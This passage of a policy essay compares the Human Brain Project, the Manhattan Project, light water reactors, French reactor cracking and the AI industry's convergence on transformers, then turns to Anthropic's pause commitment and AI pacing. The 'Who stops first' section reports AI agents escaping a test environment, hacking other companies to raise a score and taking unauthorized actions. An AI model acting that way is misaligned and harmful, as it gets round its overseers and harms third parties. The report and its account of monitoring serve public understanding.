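The pressure to change the Human Brain Project came mainly from outside, whereas DARPA changed course when new managers arrived. Markram had explained his method in public for years, so any neuroscientist could judge it. Outsiders knew less about how the project was managed. Frégnac and Laurent doubted that even all the partners had seen the 180-page draft of their next agreement, and the conflicts of interest were not described in detail until the mediation.

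The critics could also object at little financial risk. They worked at universities and institutes across Europe and beyond, and most did not depend on the project for their salaries. The field had other funders, such as the German government, which had put more than €200 million into the Bernstein network. But the project needed the critics, because its databases would be empty without their data and half its budget depended on partners. The boycott therefore threatened data and funding that the Commission could not easily replace.

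The protest also came early, before the Commission had approved the second phase. The first had cost about €55 million, or 5.5 percent of the announced €1 billion. The Commission funded the project in stages of about two years and could refuse to renew it each time. But reviews alone might not have been enough, because Theil found that the Commission began to mention the governance problems only after the open letter.

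American neuroscientists had similar doubts about their own government's BRAIN Initiative, announced in 2013, and its organizers addressed them before choosing a method. They paused the program for a year while 15 experts held public workshops. The resulting program develops tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and many teams compete for its grants. The Human Brain Project made some of the same changes, but only after a revolt.

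The European protesters had interests of their own. Markram told Miryam Naddaf, for a 2023 Nature article reprinted in Scientific American, that there had been a dispute over funding for the project's various arms. The grants that the protesters proposed would also have gone to researchers like them. These interests do not make their criticisms wrong, and people who stand to lose money have good reason to read a plan closely. They do suggest that this kind of protest may miss some mistakes. Cutting 18 laboratories angered a whole profession, but 800 people may not sign a protest against a flaw that might one day harm the public but costs no researcher a grant.

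### Under secrecy or time pressure

A secret program would lose most of these advantages. Outside scientists cannot object to a plan they have never seen, and the people who have seen it usually need the program's permission to speak and often depend on it for their income. Some proposals for an AGI program include internal channels for employees to raise objections, but these would not give anyone the power those neuroscientists had to withhold half the budget.

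Even a completely open program could have trouble correcting itself this way if it were urgent. The reformed second phase began 21 months after the open letter. Europe could tolerate that delay because a late brain simulation would do no great harm and nobody else was about to finish one. A government that believed a rival was close to AGI might see a delay of that length as losing the race. It would also have reason to buy chips and build data centers as fast as possible, so by the ninth month it could have committed far more than 5.5 percent of its money. And if it had hired most of the leading researchers to save time, there would be few qualified critics left whose pay did not depend on the program.

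## The US nuclear program: several routes to the bomb, one main reactor design

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, was extremely secret and urgent, yet it changed its methods faster than any of the programs described so far. AI policy discussions often invoke it. For example, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a US commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. After the war, the US government promoted nuclear power stations and settled early on one main design, the light water reactor. This is the most studied case of an early commitment that may have made a technology less safe.

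### Several routes to one bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, both very hard to obtain. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is hard to separate because it is almost identical to the rest. Plutonium had to come from a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built one by the start of 1942.

Lenfle writes that by 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Columbia University worked on gaseous diffusion and centrifuges in early 1942, while Berkeley tried electromagnetic separation and Chicago prepared to make plutonium. That spring James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned against discarding methods too soon, because five looked equally promising and anyone who dropped two or three of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

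The project soon narrowed its uranium separation methods to two, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and kept plutonium as a backup. Plutonium was a better hedge than a third way of separating uranium would have been, because a single problem was unlikely to block both materials. Physicists understood uranium-235 fairly well but could hardly separate it, whereas they knew almost nothing about plutonium, which was easier to separate.

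In October 1942, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the project, asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate how much material a bomb would need. They said their figure was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Since he could not plan reliably, he began building factories before the research behind them was finished. If one method was good and another promising, he wanted to build both, because time mattered more than money.

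### The crisis of 1944

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bomb under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, also had a main design and a backup. Most of its staff worked on the main one, a "gun" design that drew on years of engineering experience. A small group worked on the backup, implosion, which nobody had tried before.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, and by July its scientists were sure that the gun design would never work with it. That left the project without a workable design for a plutonium bomb. The gun could still use uranium, but the uranium plants were far behind schedule and had not produced enough.

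Oppenheimer was able to reorganize the laboratory around implosion in two weeks because the backup group already had results to build on. Groves reluctantly agreed to pay for a test of the new design, and the test succeeded in July 1945.

The uranium plants recovered by combining methods, a possibility that Nelson's fighter example doesn't cover. The project had rejected thermal diffusion at the beginning, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich the uranium slightly before the other plants enriched it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, and by the spring of 1945 all three methods were working in sequence. Lenfle concludes that managers who pursue several approaches in parallel don't have to choose one, since they can also combine them or add new ones along the way. The project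 could add thermal diffusion only because a second sponsor, the navy, had supported its development.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The bomb was in some ways an easier goal than AGI. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* points out that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. The paper goes too far in saying that the project needed very little new physics, because Groves's factor of ten and the plutonium crisis show that the scientists lacked many important facts. But they knew why a bomb should work, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of what produces general intelligence.

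The bomb project also had a clear test of success, the explosion in the desert, whereas researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. This disagreement makes parallel paths harder to manage, because a sponsor needs some way to tell which approach is ahead. It also makes them harder to combine. The uranium plants all made the same product in different concentrations, so one could pass its output to the next, but two different approaches to AI may have nothing so simple to exchange.

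Groves also had a wartime budget. The project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in recent prices, and Martin and Halina doubted that any government would spend that much on a single AI effort in peacetime. This objection is weaker now that AI companies have spent far more. It still matters for parallel paths, because a government that can afford one leading AI effort may not be able to afford three.

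Martin and Halina see one strong similarity in that the people who build a technology may have little say over its use. In the 1945 Franck Report, a group of Chicago scientists urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race. The government used it anyway. Los Alamos could abandon a bomb design within weeks of learning that it would fail, but scientists who objected to the project's purpose had no similar influence. The laboratory's ability to correct technical mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it could have corrected a dangerous policy.

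### How light water got its lead

A nuclear power station uses the heat of a chain reaction to make steam, which drives a turbine. The reactor needs a coolant to carry the heat away, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. In a light water reactor, ordinary water is both the coolant and the moderator. Some other designs use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

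In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that light water reactors became the main design because they had a head start, although people considered other technologies better. The head start came from the US Navy. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor program, wanted a compact power source for submarines, and using ordinary water allowed a small reactor. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its next nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, but soon replaced it with a light water model, having compared the two only for use in submarines.

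In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that controlled American nuclear research, chose Rickover to build the country's first large civilian nuclear power station. He adapted a design intended for an aircraft carrier, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Government money then helped utilities build more reactors, and American loans and fuel made light water reactors attractive in Europe. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light water plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them.

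Those sales fit one of Liebowitz and Margolis's objections to Arthur's model, that a design's owner can cut prices to win the first customers. But here the owners of the leading design cut prices, which widened its lead. By the time rival reactors were ready for the market, utilities and manufacturers had years of experience with light-water reactors.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* supports much of this account. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and light water was not an obvious commercial choice. Light water later took the lead, but Canada's government paid to develop heavy water reactors, which still supply power there.

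The AEC concentrated its effort to make nuclear power competitive quickly. Kenneth Davis, its director of reactor development in 1955, believed that political support would otherwise fade, and that the only way to succeed was to choose one design and improve it step by step. The AEC did fund small experimental reactors of several other types, but these could not provide the experience that came from full-size light-water plants.

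### Weinberg's warnings

The most prominent critic of this choice was Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He had proposed pressurized light water for submarines and, according to a biographical note to his essay in *Salvaging the Atomic Age*, held or shared the patent for the first light water reactor. He was surprised when the AEC made light water the main design for power stations.

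Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography* (2022) collects his later comments. The site promotes a reactor type Weinberg favored, but it gives page numbers for the quotations. He wrote that the early developers "almost never compared the intrinsic safety" of light water with that of other designs. They assumed that engineers could make any reactor safe by adding protective systems, and nobody systematically compared how many each design would need. He therefore called Davis's insistence on a single design premature. He also rejected a publicist's claim that the industry had chosen light water for its safety, saying the navy had chosen it because it was compact and simple.

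The lack of a comparison matters because light-water reactors have a well-known weakness. After operators stop the chain reaction, the radioactive fuel keeps producing heat, at first several percent of the reactor's full power. If the cooling water escapes and backup systems fail to replace it, the fuel can melt. This happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

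Weinberg's laboratory was developing a molten-salt reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid. It can run at low pressure, and in an emergency the fuel can drain into tanks that cool without pumps. Supporters of gas-cooled reactors argued that a large mass of graphite heats up slowly, which gives operators more time to respond, and that a gas coolant cannot boil away.

By the late 1960s the AEC had made another early commitment. It wanted a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, and chose a version cooled by liquid metal. Weinberg wrote that the AEC set up an office for this type but none for the type he was working on, so his project gradually died. He thought the developers of an unfamiliar technology had to show that it worked and then persuade people who were intellectually and emotionally attached to something else.

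Weinberg also kept questioning the safety of existing reactors. Chet Holifield, a congressman who had great influence over the nuclear budget, finally told him that if he was concerned about safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy." Weinberg lost his post in 1973. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), he confirmed that officials had been "out to get me fired", though he thought he had left at an appropriate time and credited Holifield with funding a great deal of research.

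Weinberg understood the technology as well as anyone, but his laboratory depended on the AEC, the agency he was criticizing. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated those jobs in 1974. Weinberg also had an interest in the dispute, since a decision against light water or the liquid-metal breeder might have brought his own project more money.

### Were the rivals really safer?

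Some later writers are more certain than the evidence allows. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says light-water reactors blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical." *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

But the rival designs had serious problems too. Fuel melted in a French gas-cooled reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in 1969. Britain ordered an advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. An American helium-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, closed in 1989 after years of breakdowns. Graphite did not guarantee safety either, since the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was graphite-moderated and water-cooled. Oak Ridge ran a small molten-salt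 reactor successfully from 1965 to 1969, but nobody built a full-size power station of that kind, so there was no commercial record to judge the design by.

Some of these problems might have disappeared with practice. Light water reactors became more reliable partly because engineers built and ran so many of them, and no rival design had the same chance. Nobody can now say which design would have been safest after equal investment, so Cowan's explanation of why light water won is stronger than the claim that it was inferior. Light water became the world's main source of nuclear electricity, so it was not a dead end. The clearest mistake was committing to it without seriously comparing its safety with that of other designs, when changing course would have been much cheaper.

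The commitment also made later improvements harder to sell. Weinberg found that the industry had no interest in a new type of reactor advertised as safer than its existing ones. Companies may have feared that such a reactor would make the public question the safety of the old ones.

### France changes designs, then standardizes

A state can give up its own reactor design, as France did. France's first power reactors used graphite and carbon dioxide and ran on natural uranium, so the country did not need American enriched fuel. They could also make plutonium for French weapons. Hecht's *Political Designs* examines two of these reactors as products of postwar politics as well as of engineering.

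Around 1969 the French government dropped gas-graphite reactors, despite national prestige and years of experience with them, for light water reactors, which the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), considered cheaper. Switching would have been harder without a foreign example, but American companies were already selling light water reactors that worked.

France then connected 58 light water reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, built in a few standard series. Operators could share training, spare parts and lessons across plants. Even Yves Marignac, a nuclear expert at the négaWatt institute and a critic of French energy policy, says a standardized fleet is an advantage for safe operation.

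The disadvantage became clear in the autumn of 2021. OPECST's *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte* (2022), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing, gives the accounts of EDF, its regulators and its critics. During a routine inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF's ultrasonic equipment picked up unusual signals in pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor in an emergency. The company cut out sections of pipe and found cracks five to six millimeters deep in steel three centimeters thick. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical strain and the surrounding water together crack the metal.

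EDF shut down Civaux 2 and found similar defects there, so it also shut down the two reactors of the same series at Chooz. An inspection then revealed a crack at Penly 1, which belongs to an older series. EDF searched ten years of inspection records for signals like those at Civaux and shut down seven more reactors, which brought the total to twelve.

Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of shutdown. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, counted about fifteen reactors that EDF had stopped or kept offline for longer because of the cracks. In August 2022, SpaceWar reported that 32 of France's 56 reactors were offline, but some were having routine maintenance. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, nuclear output that year fell by 23 percent, to 279 terawatt-hours. Cracking caused only part of the fall, since EDF had already planned a major overhaul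 and had postponed other maintenance during the pandemic.

### Where the flaw came from

The investigation found large differences between the series. The reactor numbers below come from ASN, and the last column gives EDF's assessment at the hearing.

| Series | Power of each reactor, megawatts | Reactors | Susceptibility to the cracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 and CPY | 900 | 32 | Little or very little |
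| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | Little or very little |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | Susceptible |
| N4 | 1,450 | 4 | Highly susceptible |

The main cause of the problems was the layout of the pipes. EDF (2025) explains that hot and cold water can settle in layers in horizontal sections. The layers strain the metal because its hotter parts expand more than its colder ones. EDF also lists temperature and the welding method as influences. The public institute that advises ASN suspected oxygen in the water too, but had not convinced EDF by the time of the hearing. Age does not explain the pattern, because the oldest reactors had the fewest problems.

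The 900-megawatt reactors follow a Westinghouse design that is common around the world. French engineers had changed the pipe layout in the larger models, and ASN's chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, knew of no foreign reactors with comparable pipes. The fault therefore came from domestic changes, not from light water in general or the imported design, and France repeated those changes in 16 reactors before anyone discovered the problem. France had little warning from reactors abroad, where EDF found only one similar case, stress corrosion detected in 2020 in a pipe at Japan's Ohi 3 reactor.

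Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking* describes building reactors in series as a mixed blessing. A crack in one reactor cast doubt on all the others in its series, but it also meant inspectors knew exactly where to look. If all 56 reactors had been different, fewer might have had the flaw, but EDF would have learned much less from each inspection. Differences between the series limited how far the problem spread, since 40 of the reactors were much less susceptible to cracking.

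### Safety when everyone needs the electricity

The cracks caused no accident. EDF calculated that the fuel in its 1,300-megawatt reactors would stay intact even if two of the emergency pipes broke at once, and the public institute reached the same conclusion. But Doroszczuk said that in some cases there was no margin before a crack became large enough for the pipe to break when the emergency system started. Marignac pointed out that about ten reactors had run for 15 to 20 years with undetected cracks in a vital safety system.

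Marignac's larger concern was that France depended too heavily on these reactors to shut them down freely. EDF stopped all four N4 reactors after finding the problem at Civaux, but did not stop all twelve P'4 reactors after finding it at Penly. He thought the need for electricity explained the difference. EDF and ASN both denied trading safety for power, and Doroszczuk said ASN had justified every decision on safety grounds.

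The denials are not entirely convincing in EDF's case. Its representative, Cédric Lewandowski, told the same hearing that EDF had not reinforced the pipes with metal sleeves because qualifying that method could take years, and EDF could not wait that long when it had to secure the electricity supply. This shows that supply affected EDF's options, though it doesn't prove that the repairs it chose were less safe. ASN had already warned in 2013, as it recalled in its 2022 report, that the country needed enough spare generating capacity to shut down several reactors at once.

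French critics had better access to information than Weinberg's allies had in the early 1970s. ASN published its letters to EDF, local committees held public meetings, and Marignac could question EDF's account in parliament, though he said that much information was still unavailable. But better access could not make up for EDF's ultrasonic equipment, which it used to look for another kind of damage and which could not measure the depth of these cracks. For the first half of 2022, engineers had to cut out welds and examine them in a laboratory. EDF developed a better ultrasonic method within a year. In 2023 inspectors found further defects in welds repaired during the reactors' original construction, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that EDF would have to check hundreds more.

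## How competing AI companies settled on the transformer

Nearly all the leading AI companies use the transformer, a neural network architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. They converged on it while competing and without anyone ordering them to, whereas France's reactors are alike because one state utility ordered them in series. Until 2017, neural network research had survived partly on public and charitable money.

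### Who paid for neural networks before they worked

For much of the period between the late 1980s and 2012, most AI researchers thought neural networks had little future. Three who persisted, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had help from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity supported by Canadian governments and private donors. Sandusky writes in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) that Hinton joined CIFAR in 1987, soon after moving from the United States to the University of Toronto. CIFAR and a federal research council paid for his work while other funding came and went.

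In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program on how brains learn to interpret what they see and how machines might do the same. LeCun joined the program too (Farrow 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’*), and he, Hinton and Bengio later shared the Turing Award. The program's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

CIFAR has an interest in emphasizing its own role, and other funders mattered too. DARPA had begun to support neural networks under Schwartz, and LeCun did some of his best-known early work at the telephone company AT&T, on networks that read handwritten numbers on checks. The field therefore had public, charitable and corporate funders in two countries, and none of them could end it by withdrawing its support. CIFAR also let the researchers choose their methods, whereas Japan's ministry had specified a programming language and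 a speed.

Companies invested heavily in neural networks only once the results were obvious. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet, which they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Within about a year, Google had hired Hinton and Facebook had hired LeCun. Companies had done much less to support neural networks during the years when the approach was unpopular.

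### What a transformer does

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A transformer then repeats two steps through dozens of layers:

1. Attention compares each token with the ones before it and mixes in information from the most relevant. In "The reactor leaked, so the ministry closed it", the numbers for "it" might take most of their new information from "reactor".
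2. A small network processes each token's updated numbers separately.

After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. Training repeats this prediction over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the network's connections to reduce the errors.

Earlier language networks usually read a text in order, finishing each token before starting the next, so a passage of 1,000 tokens took 1,000 sequential steps. A transformer in training works on all 1,000 positions at once, and the number of sequential steps depends on how many layers it has. This suits graphics processors, which have thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at the same time.

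Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. That was a good reason to look for something better, but by then the transformer worked well and Google had published it, so any rival could adopt it. OpenAI did so in 2018 with its first GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer".

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the title term of *The Hardware Lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure. Neural networks lost out while researchers had only ordinary processors, which were too slow to train large ones. That changed with graphics chips, whose development was paid for by video game players and which happened to suit neural networks.

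Light water reactors had a similar start, since the navy developed them for submarines. ICOT designed processors to suit its software, whereas the AI researchers chose methods that suited chips the industry was already improving. Their approach is a much safer way to get a working system soon, but it gives the chipmakers' earlier customers some influence over which ideas researchers pursue.

Hooker warned that pursuing unconventional ideas becomes more expensive as chips become more specialized. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to today's models, arguing that engineers who optimize chips for transformers may neglect designs that would be better in the long run. This is another example of Arthur's learning by use, with the chip industry improving alongside the AI industry. Neither paper shows that a better architecture has actually lost, though, and the hardware lottery would make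 that hard to show.

### What still varies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the main Chinese developers all built their language models on the transformer. Companies now keep many details of their best models secret, but the published variations on the transformer fall into a few types.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, which makes a large model cheaper to run. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, had eight experts in each layer and used two for each token, so processing a token took only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion adjustable numbers.

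State-space models reduce the computation needed to process long texts. They keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The summary can lose details, such as a telephone number from many pages earlier, so hybrid models keep some attention layers. In Jamba, a 2024 hybrid from the Israeli company AI21, one layer in eight uses attention.

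Text diffusion models start with a passage of blanks or scrambled tokens and improve many of them at once over several passes. Google showed an experimental one in 2025. *Beyond Moore's Law* treats text diffusion as an alternative to transformers, but most such models have a transformer inside and mainly change how it generates text.

| Approach | Network | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
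| Standard language model | Transformer | The next token |
| Mixture of experts | Transformer that uses only some of its parts for each token | The next token |
| State-space hybrid | Mostly running summaries, with some attention | The next token |
| Text diffusion | Usually a transformer | Missing or scrambled tokens |
| World model of LeCun's type | Often a transformer | A summary of the missing or future part of a scene |

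The first four approaches are based on the premise that a large network can become generally intelligent by first learning to predict text. If that premise is false, all four will fall short. The world model in the last row is not based on it, but still relies on large neural networks that learn from data.

### Money for world models

A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, such as what will happen if a robot pushes a cup off a table. LeCun wants it to predict a simplified description of the result, so that it doesn't spend computation on the position of every shard. He left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and started AMI Labs to develop this kind of model. He considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

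The company has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), about what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years, before adjusting for inflation. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Odyssey also raised €267 million, with money from Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, and the chipmakers can sell processors to either side, so some of the companies that profit most from language models are hedging by funding an alternative.

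The best evidence that competition preserves alternatives is that LeCun raised a billion dollars while disagreeing with almost the whole industry. Weinberg, by contrast, lost his post and his project ended when he disagreed with the Atomic Energy Commission about reactors.

LeCun's fame helps him raise money, and the sum is still small next to what companies spend on language models. The technical results so far are mixed. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that new papers by researchers close to LeCun had given his training method a firmer mathematical basis, but had also shown that existing models of this type were brittle. In an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he was still describing plans for AMI. Nothing from AMI has yet displaced a leading language model.

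LeCun thinks language models are a dead end but not dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI is already surpassing people in one domain after another, so he wants the industry to slow down.

### Lock-in or success?

Nobody has shown that the AI industry is locked in to the transformer, because nobody has shown a better architecture that the industry is failing to adopt. Companies can also move away from the transformer gradually. They can try a new type of layer in a small model, and if it works, put it into a large one that runs on the same chips.

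But no radically different design has had as much money, data and engineering as the transformer, so its lead is partly due to the extra work put into it. The reactor designs were hard to compare for the same reason. To make a fair comparison, a company would have to build a rival at full size while its competitors spent the same money improving what they already had. That is probably a bad investment for one company, even if the whole industry would benefit from the answer.

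In a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, according to van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The question covered all current approaches and did not mention transformers, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. The sample also matters, because academics can rarely train the largest models, while company researchers can but have a financial reason to be optimistic. Asked about priorities, 77 percent of respondents preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly.

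The majority's view looks weaker now than it did then. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science about how long it takes to solve a certain logic problem, with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, with a machine-checked proof of the main result, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

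These results do not settle whether the approach leads to AGI, which would have to handle nearly all intellectual tasks. A computer can check a proof, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the successful ones. Tasks without a clear test of success may be harder to learn this way.

The companies kept the transformer but changed a good deal around it, adding reinforcement learning, tools and long periods of reasoning to models first trained to predict text. So far, the convergence looks more like success than lock-in, at least as to whether the approach works. It doesn't show whether competing companies can stop if the approach works but is dangerous.

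### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as serious help with biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

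The first version of the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety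 restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone, such as protection against the most capable government hackers. Anthropic had hoped the government would act once the dangers became clear, but the government was more interested in competitiveness.

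Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. It also said it would still delay development if it had a clear lead over all its competitors, or if all the competitors near the front had strong safety measures that it did not yet match. The first promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it applies when a delay would hurt the company least and lapses in a close race, when every developer is under the most pressure to cut corners.

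### What the critics replied

Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They pointed out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and then defended the release would attract less attention. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker terms without the new reports. On balance, they still preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

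Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless. The old exception weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but Williams and Freund note that the company had let people believe the pause was binding.

In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning others of the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The first accusation is harder to answer than the second, where "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the signers,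 who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI as fast as possible.

Some of these critics also lead or helped found other AI companies, including Hugging Face and xAI. They had a commercial reason to criticize Anthropic and did not need its permission or money. Few critics inside a state program have had that advantage. Competition can expose a developer's faults in this way, but it helps less when all the developers have the same fault.

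### Who stops first

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the claim that pausing alone would put anyone at too great a disadvantage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, apparently to get a better score on a security test. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one, a model took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

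More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, but if only one continues, it gains 4 and its rival gains 0. Each company is better off by 1 if it continues, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and gain 1 each, although they would each gain 3 if both paused.

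Yet OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks, and Anthropic for several, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which had taught their models to pursue a high score by unacceptable means. OpenAI added monitoring that automatically halts a model if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic built a similar tool. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. By September 22, the two companies were releasing cheaper models within hours of each other, Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?*.

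On November 30 Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

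Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, so investors do not seem to have punished it for stopping alone. This is weak evidence, because weekend rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in code-breaking could also have raised the price. A six-week delay also costs a company near the front of the field much less than an open-ended pause would.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull its rivals toward better practices. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, which then often become interested in the same policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's standards are inadequate. A company that has to lead in order to set an example also encourages everyone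 else to go faster.

Amodei now wants legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The difference suggests roughly how cautious the company thinks it can be when acting alone. A government could impose the longer wait on every company in its country, but if it saw itself as a competitor, it might be no more willing to slow down than the companies are. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

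## China's mix of state direction and competing approaches

China has the most state-guided of today's large AI efforts, but its government has not told developers which architecture to use. The companies behind the leading Chinese models chose their own designs and, like their American rivals, settled on transformers. The government sets goals and pays for some of the research, but it does not have the final say over technical direction, so this is not a state-directed program in the full sense. The government is more insistent about hardware because it wants Chinese chips to replace American ones.

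### What the plans specify

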